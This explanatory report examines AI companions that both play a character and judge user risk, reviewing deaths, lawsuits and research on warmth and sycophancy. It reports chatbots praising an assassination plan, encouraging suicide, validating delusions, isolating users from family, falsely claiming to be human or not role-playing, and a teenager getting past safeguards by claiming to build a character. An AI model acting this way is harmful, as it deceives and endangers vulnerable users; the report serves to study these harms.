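# AI companions and vulnerable users: the risks when one model supplies both the character and the judgement

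## What is an AI companion, and what does it mean for one model to be both character and judge?

An AI companion is a conversational product that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether as a friend, a romantic partner or a favourite character from a novel. Current companions run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. The developer or the user supplies a persona (a character with a name, a history, a temperament and a relationship to the user), and the model writes that character's lines. Often the same model also decides how to respond to signs of risk, such as when the user mentions suicide, describes a delusion or starts dropping their friends. A product that uses one model for both tasks is called a single-model companion. After several deaths and lawsuits, researchers have been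 asking whether playing the character interferes with judging the risk.

Researchers disagree slightly about what counts as an AI companion. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, start from systems designed for sustained social and emotional interaction, though they note that some users also steer general-purpose assistants into relationships. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, count any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. The wider definition better fits how people use AI.

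Some AI companions are dedicated apps, such as Replika, which is advertised on its website as "Always here to listen and talk. Always on your side." Character.AI and Chai host large libraries of characters written by users. Chaiverse's *Prompt Guiding Explained*, a guide for people who submit models to Chai, gives a figure of about five million characters for that app. Other companions are part of general products. Elon Musk's company xAI added animated characters to its Grok chatbot for paying subscribers, including Ani, a flirtatious anime woman. Still other companions are ordinary assistants that users have grown attached to. *Counterfeit Companionship* (Claypool, 2026) recounts that when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5 in August 2025, attached users protested so strongly that the company gave paying customers the old model back. This kind of companion may have no written character.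 The user has bonded with the assistant persona, the helpful and cautious character that developers train a model to adopt by default, or with a variant of it that developed over months of chat.

### How a companion reply is made

A developer first trains the model on general text and then tunes it on judgements of its answers, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer people prefer. Developers of general-purpose models use this stage to instil the assistant persona, but a companion company may tune for something else. MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the Talkie and Xingye apps, trains its role-play model on signals such as how long users stay and when they press "regenerate" to get a different version of a line. Its in-house test of the model counts any break of character as an error.

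After that, each time the user sends a message, the app's software assembles one long text and sends it to the model. The character card, a written description of the persona, comes at or near the top. The cards that Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote for their safety tests in *CompanionSafe* have three fields: a name, a description of who the character is and how they know the user, and a personality (temperament and manner of speaking). Chai's cards contain a name, a persona and a sample conversation.

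A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The default in Chai's guide is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is under 400 words of English. The persona may fill up to half of the window and always stays there, while the sample conversation loses its oldest lines as the real one grows. Many models have far longer windows, but a model with one this small would soon lose a user's remark about not wanting to wake up tomorrow, while keeping the persona.

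Many products also add stored memories to the model's input, using notes that the software retrieves from earlier conversations. Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* treats memory and persona as separate, since a chatbot can have one with little or none of the other. Companions tend to have both. Character.AI's Lorebook, introduced in 2026, lets creators attach places and backstories to a character so that they carry over between chats. The input can therefore include invented facts about the character's home town alongside true ones about the user's divorce. The conversation so far comes last, ending with the newest message.

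Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, and researchers have organised it for role-play in different ways. *Thinking in Character* (2025) gives a template written in the persona's own voice. It opens with the character's name and profile, repeats what the user has just said and continues with "First, I feel...". In a serious scene, the thoughts should reflect the character's emotional reactions, values and past. The template in *Understanding Generalization in Role-Playing Models via Information Theory* (2025) is more detached from the character, with entries for the user's state and the tone that would suit them as well as for staying in character. Both are research methods, not evidence of how commercial companions reason, but they show that a designer can choose whether the reasoning includes the user's condition.

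Finally the model writes the reply one token at a time, with some randomness in each choice, so "regenerate" can produce a different reply. In some products, a second model, called a guard model, then reads the conversation and flags, blocks or changes risky replies before the user sees them.

### Two jobs in one reply

An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Ines moved to a new city in March and knows few people there. Her companion is Marek, whose character card describes him as a 31-year-old baker who has been her boyfriend for eight months and is tender, teasing and a bit jealous. The stored notes record that she sleeps badly and has quarrelled with her friend Ana. Late one Friday she tells Marek that she has cancelled on Ana again and that her evenings with him are the only part of the day she likes. She asks whether she should just stop seeing her friends.

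One of the model's jobs is to work out what Marek would say. Going by his character card, he would be flattered and tell Ines that he has missed her all day, that Ana never deserved her, and that he would love to have her to himself. That is perfectly good as fiction. The model's other job is to work out what is happening to Ines, who is lonely, tired and asking a real question whose answer could leave her lonelier. Judged that way, the answer is no, probably with a question about how she has been sleeping.

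The two jobs need not conflict. Marek could tease her for cancelling, say he'd be a poor boyfriend if he were her whole week, and tell her to ring Ana in the morning. To produce that reply, the model has to detect the risk, give it more weight than the jealousy on his character card, and find words that still sound like Marek. If any of these steps fails, the transcript looks the same, with a jealous boyfriend agreeing that friends are overrated. A reader can't tell from that line whether the model missed the risk or detected it and stayed in character anyway, and the two faults would need different repairs.

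Ines may also be writing a story. Nguyen and colleagues reviewed 155 transcripts donated by Replika and Character.AI users by hand and set aside 41 that consisted only of role-played storytelling, because a user's lines in a story do not necessarily reflect the user's own state of mind. The researchers had whole transcripts and plenty of time, but a companion has to tell fiction from confession in the middle of the scene. If it treats every dark plot as an emergency, it will be useless to the many people who use it for storytelling.

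Training can also bias the answer. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The Future of Privacy Forum names RLHF as one contributor, since tuning for user satisfaction can favour a pleasing answer over one that confronts a delusion. Tuning for engagement could plausibly have a similar effect. MiniMax calls session length a "high-fidelity predictor of satisfaction", and a reply that persuades Ines to go to bed and then have breakfast with Ana makes for a short session. The company also reports that users press "regenerate" around confessions and other emotional turning points until they get the moment they wanted, so Ines may replace even a sensible answer from Marek. None of this proves that MiniMax's model flatters people. The company discards signals that fall below a quality floor, and it doesn't report measuring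 sycophancy.

### One model or several

Ines's question could pass through quite different systems, depending on the product. The simplest consists of a model and a character card. SillyTavern, a free role-play program, lets people combine character cards with a model they host themselves. Unless they add a filter, the only protection is whatever caution the model learned in training. Liao and colleagues tested models in roughly this setup. Each model received the card, the conversation so far and a fixed cue to respond, with no hint of what danger to look for.

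An outside filter takes over less of the judging than one might expect. The model that plays Marek still drafts every line, and the filter blocks only what it can detect. A filter trained to spot instructions for self-harm could easily pass a boyfriend's remark that Ana never deserved her. Other products send risky conversations to a different model, which then writes the answer. The risk still has to be detected before the switch, and if the model in character does this, it remains both character and judge until then.

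It is usually hard to tell where a given product falls in this range, because companies disclose little. Even the identity of the underlying model can be unclear. Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers, reported that Chai was deploying more than 100 models a week, so "Chai's model" has no fixed meaning. According to AI Engineer's *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, Character.AI developed its own family of models, Kaiju, but was already moving away from them when it publicly described the engineering. MiniMax's account of its role-play model covers training data and narrative pacing in unusual detail but mentions safety in only one line, a scoring criterion for how well models balance "safety boundaries with emotional interaction".

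"Single-model" is therefore best understood as a matter of degree, depending on how much of the judgement about the user rests on the model playing the character. With a self-hosted model in SillyTavern, that may be all of it. In a product with good filters and a separate model for emergencies, it may be much less, but the model playing Marek would still have to judge the ordinary evenings when Ines cancels on Ana again and nothing triggers those safeguards.

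### Who uses companions, and who is vulnerable

Survey estimates of AI companion use range from 4% of American adults to 72% of American teenagers, and much of the gap comes from differences in the survey questions. The 4% is the share who said they used chatbots "for companionship" in Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults that February. The share was 7% among those under 30 and 1% among those 65 and over. For emotional support or advice, it was 10% overall, 20% among those under 30 and 2% among those 65 and over. Only 3% of adults used Character.ai, while 44% used ChatGPT, so much of that support probably comes from general assistants.

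Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed more broadly in May 2026 and found that 27% of US adults who use the internet had social or emotional interactions with assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Of these users, 31% considered the chatbot a friend, and 51% agreed that talking to it helped when they were stressed or upset. Most were not deeply attached. 36% said they would not miss it at all if they could no longer talk to it about personal matters. 59% still preferred talking to friends or family, while 11% preferred the AI.

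The 72% comes from the advocacy group Common Sense Media, which surveyed 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in April and May 2025. Robb, who led the research, reports that 72% had ever used an AI companion and 33% had used one for social interaction and relationships. In *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025), Common Sense Media defined companions broadly, telling respondents that ChatGPT or Claude could count if used as one, and giving chatting about their day as an example. McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) asked a narrower question. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, they report that 16% of teenagers had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Those two figures, from autumn 2025, are the safer guide to how many teenagers use AI in a companion-like way.

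Younger children also talk to AI about their feelings, and those who are lonely or unhappy are more likely to turn to it. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026, found that 37% of those who use AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it. The share was 45% among children who felt lonely at least some of the time and 31% among the rest. Only 5% of all the children said they would turn to a chatbot first about such problems, but 16% of those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10 did. A single survey can't establish whether loneliness leads children to use AI this way or the use makes them lonelier.

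A vulnerable user is someone at higher risk of harm because of age, isolation, distress, mental illness or a current crisis. Some of these conditions can start suddenly, so a person who began using a companion for fun can become vulnerable later. Liao and colleagues built their simulated users from 23 attributes, including mood, level of distress, money troubles and support from others. For evidence about real users, Claypool, who writes for the consumer-rights group Public Citizen and wants much tighter rules, cites a Harvard case study of Replika. It describes the company's own research, which found that heavy users tended to be struggling with physical or mental health problems or with events such as divorce or losing a job. He also cites a survey of 1,000 British teenagers by the non-profit Internet Matters, which found that 12% of the young people who used companions did so because they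 had no one else to speak to. The figure was 23% among vulnerable users, a group that included children with disabilities or special educational needs.

A companion may be a real help to someone with no one else to speak to, and heavy use alone is a poor sign of trouble. Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as the extent to which a person turns to an AI for emotional support and regulation, and they don't regard it as a problem in itself. Research on AI advice has a fairly clear test for when reliance goes too far, which is whether the user accepted a wrong output. Comfort can't be wrong in that way, and nobody can say how many hours of it are too many, so they define emotional overreliance by the quality of the dependence, as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. Ines relies on Marek if she tells him about her day every night, and overrelies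 on him if she drops Ana because Marek is enough, or can't make up her mind about anything until she has asked him. Whether overreliance causes harm is a separate question, since some people depend on a companion in this way and come to no visible harm.

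## What has gone wrong so far?

Since 2021, a series of deaths and violent incidents has brought private conversations with AI companions into public view. The evidence is easier to check in some cases than in others. A criminal court heard it in the earliest case, but in most of the others the public has seen only excerpts that a family or its lawyers chose, and the company disputes what those excerpts mean.

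### Characters on companion products

On Christmas Day 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, 19, who was carrying a loaded crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle. He told an officer he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had joined Replika and created an AI girlfriend, Sarai, with whom he exchanged more than 5,000 messages, many of them sexual. When he told Sarai he was an assassin, she replied that she was impressed. When he wrote that his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, Sarai called this very wise, and later told him he would be able to do it. Chail came to believe that Sarai was an angel and that they would be together after his death.

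The exchanges are unusually well documented because Chail pleaded guilty and the prosecution read them out at the Old Bailey. In October 2023 Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him to nine years, beginning in a psychiatric hospital. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had had homicidal thoughts and acted on them before then. Months before he created Sarai, Chail had applied for military and police jobs that might bring him near the royal family. The idea was therefore his own, though Sarai may well have strengthened it. Sarai's replies suit the role of an adoring girlfriend, but the court had no reason to ask why the software produced them, and Luka, the company behind Replika, was not a party to the case. The messages predate ChatGPT by almost a year and came from much weaker technology than today's.

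In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported the suicide of a man in his thirties, whom it called Pierre, after six weeks of conversations with a character named Eliza on Chai. His widow shared the chat logs. Pierre had become extremely anxious about climate change and came to believe that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed himself. Eliza encouraged the belief, asked why he hadn't died sooner if he wanted to, and told him they would live together in paradise. Some of the replies sounded jealous, including one that said he seemed to love Eliza more than his wife.

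His widow believes that he would still be alive without Eliza. No court has examined that belief, and journalists saw only the logs she gave them. Chai acknowledged the incident, and its founder said the company was adding "helpful text" beneath replies on unsafe topics. Thomas Rianlan, a co-founder, told the magazine Vice that it would be wrong to blame the freely available model Chai had built on, because Chai had done all the tuning that made its own version more emotional, fun and engaging. His account is rare first-hand information about the design, but it concerns the model that generated the replies of every character on the app, and how much Eliza's own persona contributed is unknown.

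Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to characters on Character.AI. He was closest to one based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleges that the relationship became romantic and sexual, that her son withdrew from the people around him, and that the character urged him to come home to her in their final exchange.

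In a published excerpt from an earlier chat, Setzer mentioned suicide, and the character told him not to talk like that and said she would die if she lost him. In the published lines from the last night, he wrote only of coming home, and the character begged him to do so. Both replies fit the role of a possessive lover. The first argues against suicide, but it appeals to the character's feelings and doesn't direct him to anyone who could help. The second would be harmless if by "home" he had meant his house. The model could have written it because it never detected the danger, because the earlier conversation was no longer in its context window, or because it gave that conversation too little weight.

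Character.AI expressed its condolences and contested the suit. It also said that Setzer had rewritten some of the character's replies to make them sexually explicit, which the app let users do. The company has not published what its system detected in his messages, so it is plausible but unconfirmed that the persona played a part.

The persona mattered more obviously in the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had begun to have episodes of confusion. In March 2025 he set out to meet "Big sis Billie", a character that Meta had created for its messaging apps. The transcript of their romantic chats, which Reuters obtained from his family, shows that Billie had repeatedly told him she was real and had given him an address in New York. He fell while hurrying for a train and died of his injuries three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death. He was not suicidal,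 so a self-harm filter would not have caught the problem. The danger lay in the character's claim to be a real woman, which is normal in fiction but was a serious deception for a man who could no longer tell the difference.

Kentucky's case against Character.AI concerns many users rather than one. In the *Complaint*, filed on 8 January 2026, Kentucky Attorney General Russell Coleman accuses the company and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, of designing characters to attract children and putting engagement before children's wellbeing. He objects to characters that call themselves psychologists, therapists or doctors, and quotes the company's help page, which says "Characters are good at pretending to be real". The public version redacts many of the specific allegations.

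Coleman filed an unredacted version on 7 October 2026. *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges* (Horwitz, 2026) describes several exchanges that the state dates to 2025. In one, a user already felt bad about their appearance, and a chatbot insulted it and recommended starvation. In another, a chatbot encouraged a user who was considering self-injury. A third user emailed the company's help centre in March 2025 to report that a chatbot had mocked them as a child with a mental illness and told them to kill themselves. Coleman alleges that at least some users were children, but the filing does not give everyone's age, and Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI did not immediately respond to Horwitz, though it has said it prioritises its users' safety.

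These replies are hostile, unlike the loving encouragement in the earlier cases. A character written as a school bully might well produce them, as might a model that had stopped playing a kinder role or one that a user had goaded for several pages. The published extracts don't identify the characters, so nothing reliable is known about how the persona affected the replies. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour. This result is little evidence of how the app behaved in 2025, because the company had added crisis tools and restricted open-ended chat for minors by the time of the test.

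### Assistants that became confidants

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was telling it about suicidal thoughts by November. He killed himself in April 2025. He used GPT-4o and, as far as anyone knows, had not given it a character to play. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, allege that it gradually took the place of his family. They quote replies telling Adam that his brother knew only the side of him that Adam let him see, and discouraging him from confiding in his mother. They also allege that it gave him information about suicide methods and helped him draft a note.

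OpenAI called Adam's death devastating and denied responsibility. According to the company, ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times, he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and he got around its safeguards by pretending to be "building a character". In that account, Adam introduced the fiction and ChatGPT mistakenly accepted it. His parents, however, allege that ChatGPT itself had offered to discuss suicide if the purpose was a story.

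Adam's parents also allege that OpenAI had separate software that scored messages for signs of self-harm, and that the company did nothing even though the software flagged, by their count, 377 of Adam's messages. If they are right, a system outside the model talking to Adam repeatedly detected the danger and the conversation still carried on, so detection was not the main problem.

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Eberson Adams, and then himself in August 2025. He had posted hours of his conversations with ChatGPT online, so some of the evidence was public before any lawyer selected it. He called the chatbot Bobby and treated it as a friend. The Wall Street Journal reported that he had turned on its memory feature, which let the same story continue from one chat to the next. ChatGPT affirmed his fear that his mother had put drugs in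 his car's air vents, and told him that symbols on a restaurant receipt linked her to a demon.

The estates of Adams and Soelberg have both sued OpenAI. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Adams's estate alleges ChatGPT convinced Soelberg that he was a "warrior with divine purpose", while Soelberg's estate alleges that it validated his belief that his mother was spying on him. OpenAI called the events heartbreaking and said that it was improving how ChatGPT recognises and responds to distress. Soelberg had experienced mental health crises before he started talking to Bobby. The complete logs might show whether the chatbot grew more agreeable once it had a name and a friendship to maintain, but Adams's estate alleges that OpenAI has refused to hand them over.

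A similar case against Google involves a much more developed character. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old American, began using Google's Gemini chatbot for everyday tasks in August 2025 and killed himself on 2 October. His father alleges that within those weeks Gemini had become his "wife", persuaded him that she was sentient, and sent him on missions to free her from federal agents. On one mission, he allegedly went near Miami International Airport prepared to cause mass casualties. According to his father, when Gavalas asked whether they were in a very realistic role-play, Gemini told him they were not.

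Google responded that Gemini had clarified that it was an AI and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times. Both accounts could be true. A model can give the hotline number in one message and go back to playing his wife in the next, and a user who believes in the wife may see the warning as interference by her captors. Of the cases involving general assistants, this one has the strongest sign that a persona mattered, because the alleged delusion was about the persona. Establishing whether Gavalas or Gemini began the role-play requires the full transcript, which no court has examined yet.

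### Where the lawsuits stand

As of early December 2026, no reported judgment had held a company liable for the death or injury of someone who used its chatbot as a companion. Chail's conviction concerned only his own conduct. The civil cases have produced settlements and preliminary rulings, and none of those described here has gone to trial.

In the best-known ruling, in May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal court in Orlando refused to dismiss most of Garcia's claims. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's account is true and decides whether the law would then provide a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what Character.AI's product had done to Setzer. The company had argued that the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, barred a lawsuit over a chatbot's words. Conway replied, as quoted by Futurism, that the defendants "fail to articulate" why "words strung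 together by an LLM are speech". She dismissed some claims, including one that the companies had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that point in the case, which left the company free to raise the argument again. Tech Justice Law, whose lawyers represented Garcia, therefore overstates the decision when it summarises it as holding that the output is not protected speech. Conway also let Garcia treat the app as a product, but only for claims about defects in the app itself, not the ideas expressed in it. Treating an app as a product helps plaintiffs because American law can make a manufacturer liable for a defective product even if it took reasonable care, and generally does not apply that rule to services. OpenAI's filings in its own cases describe ChatGPT as a service, according to National Law Review's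 *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

Character.AI and Google settled Garcia's case in January 2026, before a court made a final ruling on either argument. They also settled suits by families in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the parties did not disclose the terms. Google says it played no role in developing Character.AI's products. Settled claims are normally dismissed without a decision on fault, so neither a dismissal nor a settlement payment shows whether the company was at fault.

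Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), but Kentucky's suit against it continues. Two days after the filing, a coalition of 40 attorneys general asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' private chats and children's safety in any sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) refers to an investigation by several states, begun after Garcia sued, that "identified potential consumer protection and privacy violations".

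Most of the private cases against OpenAI have moved to a single court. On 3 February, Judge Stephen Murphy combined 12 California lawsuits over alleged psychological harm from ChatGPT in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). They included the suits by the Raines and Adams's estate, both of which had opposed the move. He paused the cases until a single judge could take over. They were still at an early stage in August, when MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Judge Ethan Schulman had just approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers. The suit by Soelberg's estate is proceeding separately in federal court. OpenAI had argued that it was too similar to the state case, but Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*. He left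 the allegations themselves for later.

State governments have now sued too. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, in what Rinkerman (2026) calls the first such lawsuit led by a state. Its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that these eight suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are closer to a single repeated argument than to independent investigations.

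The states mainly allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They also describe its sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to keep users engaged and dependent. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports Arizona's further allegation that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their families. In a statement quoted in Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI pointed to parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users, and said that "no system can be perfect". Because consumer-protection claims depend largely on what a company promised, a state could win without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

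### How much the cases can show

Where the logs are genuine, they show that companions on sale to the public have written dangerous things to people at risk, including praise for an assassination plan and encouragement to a man to sacrifice himself to save the planet. It is much harder to show that such messages caused a death.

Excerpts from these conversations are hard to judge partly because each side chooses what to cite. Drawing on the same months of conversation, the Raines quote the replies that isolated their son, while OpenAI counts the times the chatbot referred him to help. Both sets of messages can be real, and a reader would need the full conversation, in order, to judge whether the referrals came when he needed them. On Character.AI, users could rewrite a character's lines, so even a complete transcript would not show who wrote what without the company's records.

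Another difficulty is that many of these people were already ill or in distress. Chail had acted on his homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic, Pierre was already very anxious about the climate, and OpenAI says that Adam Raine had been suicidal for years. Distress can lead someone to spend more time with a companion, so long hours of chat before a death may be a symptom of an existing crisis. But a companion can still make an ill person worse, and ill people are among the users it most needs to handle well. The order of events can rule out some explanations. Sarai could not have caused a plan that Chail already had, whereas Gavalas's alleged belief in a sentient wife must have formed after he started talking to her.

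By late 2025, the Human Line Project, a support group for affected people and their families, had collected almost 300 reports of delusional episodes linked to chatbots. The reports show that such episodes are not confined to a few famous lawsuits. But they come from people who found the group and linked the episode to a chatbot themselves, so they don't show how many others had similar conversations without harm, or were harmed and never contacted anyone.

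Without a comparison group, a few dozen lawsuits can't show whether a chatbot causes many deaths, causes very few, or prevents more than it causes. Lawsuits also miss the deaths prevented, because people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue. In a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court order, the plaintiffs' lawyers put ChatGPT's weekly users in the United States at 67.7 million in August 2025. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year, so if ChatGPT's users were typical of the country, around 9,500 of them would die by suicide in a year even if the product had no effect. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its users worldwide, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations each week that showed signs of suicidal planning or intent.

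The cases provide the weakest evidence on what happens when one model plays a character while judging risk. Outsiders don't know what instructions most of these systems received, which filters were running, or what any filter did when it detected something. The same sentence could come from a character card, tuning for engagement, sycophancy that the model would show in any role, or a long conversation that had pushed earlier warnings out of the context window. If the parents' account is accurate, the Raine case suggests that a conversation can go badly wrong without a written character, but it can't show whether a character makes such failures more likely. Testing that requires giving a model the same messages with and without the persona and comparing the replies.

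## Does giving a model a warm character make its judgement worse?

In 2025, researchers at the University of Oxford compared versions of a model that differed only in how warmly they talked, without giving them a character to play. The warmer versions made more factual mistakes and agreed more often with users who were wrong, and the gap in accuracy grew when the user sounded sad. Other researchers have since disputed how much of this comes from warmth itself. Models that play full characters can become more or less cautious, depending on the character.

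### The Oxford experiment

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, sampled 1,617 conversations from a public collection of about 100,000 between people and ChatGPT. The sample was spread evenly over factual questions, creative writing, technical help, advice, refusals and everything else. They had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in the voice of the user's "closest and most supportive friend", and told it to validate the user's feelings and leave every fact unchanged. They checked 50 of the rewritten replies against the originals.

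They used the rewritten conversations to retrain GPT-4o itself and four open models, which ranged from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). To measure warmth, they had an older model estimate whether each reply was more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". Warmth rose sharply over the first two passes through the training data and then levelled off, so the researchers compared each original model with its version after two passes.

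The test used only questions with known answers: 500 on trivia, 500 that invite common misconceptions, 500 from medical exams and 125 about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The researchers reworded the medical questions to sound like a worried relative, so that "a 15-year-old boy" became "my brother". GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

Asked whether vegetarian food from shops commonly contains hidden meat, the warm version of Llama-70b wrote that it was so glad the user had reached out, wrongly agreed that many products can contain it, and suggested checking the labels. The reply's friendly tone and sensible-sounding advice make the error easy to miss. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which people trusted a chatbot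 more when it was more conversational, even when its information was badly wrong.

*Nature* published the Oxford study in April 2026 as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026), with an extra control and a few corrected figures. In that version, the warm models' error rates were higher than the original models' by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points. The original models got 4% to 35% of answers wrong, depending on the test, so the increase was large in relative terms.

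The abstract gives a much bigger figure, an increase of 10 to 30 points, and the researchers don't explain in the main text how they calculated it. The 7.43-point figure is an average over five models and four tests. It covers only plain questions with nothing personal added, so it is the better guide for an ordinary question. Some models did much worse than the average, and the gap was wider when the user was sad or mistaken, so the range probably describes the worse combinations of model and situation. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) turned the top of the range into "up to 30% less accurate", but a 30-point drop is not the same as a 30% drop. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 50% has lost 30 points but is 37.5% less accurate.

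To test the effect of personal messages, the researchers added a sentence to each question that expressed a feeling, a relationship with the chatbot, or how much was at stake. When that sentence expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. The preprint calls this nearly double the gap on plain questions and the Nature article calls it a 60% increase, but the descriptions differ only because the figure for plain questions changed from 6.8 points to 7.43.

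Anger, happiness and closeness to the chatbot made no significant difference, and admiration for it narrowed the gap to 5.24 points. The closeness result is mildly reassuring for companions, but the test was one affectionate sentence before a trivia question, which is a poor stand-in for eight months with a boyfriend like Marek.

The researchers also tested sycophancy by adding a wrong answer to the question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both the original and the warm models then made more errors, but the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', or 12.1 points higher if the user also expressed an emotion. Since the gap was already about 7 points on plain questions, roughly 4 of the 11 points reflect a greater tendency to go along with the user. Strong emotion and a false belief often occur together in the cases that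 reached the courts and newspapers, including Pierre's.

### What the controls rule out

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the errors. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice exam and a set of school mathematics problems, except that the smallest lost 8.6 points on the multiple-choice exam. Most had therefore kept their general knowledge and ability to reason. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before, so weaker safeguards are an unlikely explanation. A developer who checked only exam scores and refusals would have found little wrong.

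Reply length could also have explained the extra errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth still added 6.99 points to the error rate.

They then retrained three of the models on the same conversations, rewritten in a cold style that was direct, brief and free of emotion. The cold models mostly didn't get worse, with error rates ranging from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. This is good evidence against the idea that any retraining would have done the same damage, but the cold and warm replies may have differed in more than warmth. GPT-4o was also trained with a gentler setting for the cold version than for the warm one, because the process was unstable.

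The last control is the most relevant to companions. The researchers instructed three models to be warm without retraining them. Accuracy often fell here too, though by less and not on every model or test. When the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b. A character card is also an instruction, so a developer might cause the problem without retraining a model.

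However, the models in the study presented themselves as AI assistants rather than playing characters, and Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish warmth training from role-play. They also tested single questions with clear right answers, unlike the question of whether Ines should stop seeing her friends. They did find early signs that warm models were also too ready to affirm users who asked for personal advice. They think their tests could understate the problem, because real companions may be trained on much more intimate conversations. The tests could also overstate it, because commercial training may be more careful and few real messages combine sadness with a factual question. All five models date from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best.

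It is unclear why warmth would reduce accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn this trade-off from human writing, where kind people often soften the truth, or from human raters who prefer a warm answer to a correct one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports the second explanation with a mathematical analysis. Suppose a model would agree with a mistaken user in 30% of its possible replies, but agreement appears in half of the replies that raters score highest. Training the model to produce high-scoring replies will then make it agree more often, even if nobody wanted that. More training pressure makes the effect stronger.

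### Is warmth really the cause?

The Oxford study did not retrain the models on the same conversations with the chatbot's original replies, which would have been a useful comparison. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, using three small open models and 15,870 conversations from the same public source. They trained one version of each model on the original replies, another on warm rewrites, and a third on replies whose tone suited the subject.

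The versions trained on the original replies also got worse, often by more than the warm ones. Llama lost 9 points on the misconceptions test with either kind of reply. DeepSeek lost 14 points on trivia with the original replies and 5 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that much of the damage comes from a mismatch between the long chats used for training and the mostly short questions used in the tests.

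This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't overturn the Oxford result. Two of the three models also became much worse at mathematics when trained on the original replies (by 14 points for Llama and 27 for DeepSeek), whereas the Oxford models did not. Their retraining used about ten times as many conversations, which may have done general damage that hid a smaller effect of warmth. Mismatched training material also can't easily explain why the cold models in Oxford stayed accurate. Warmth probably contributes to the errors, but how much is uncertain.

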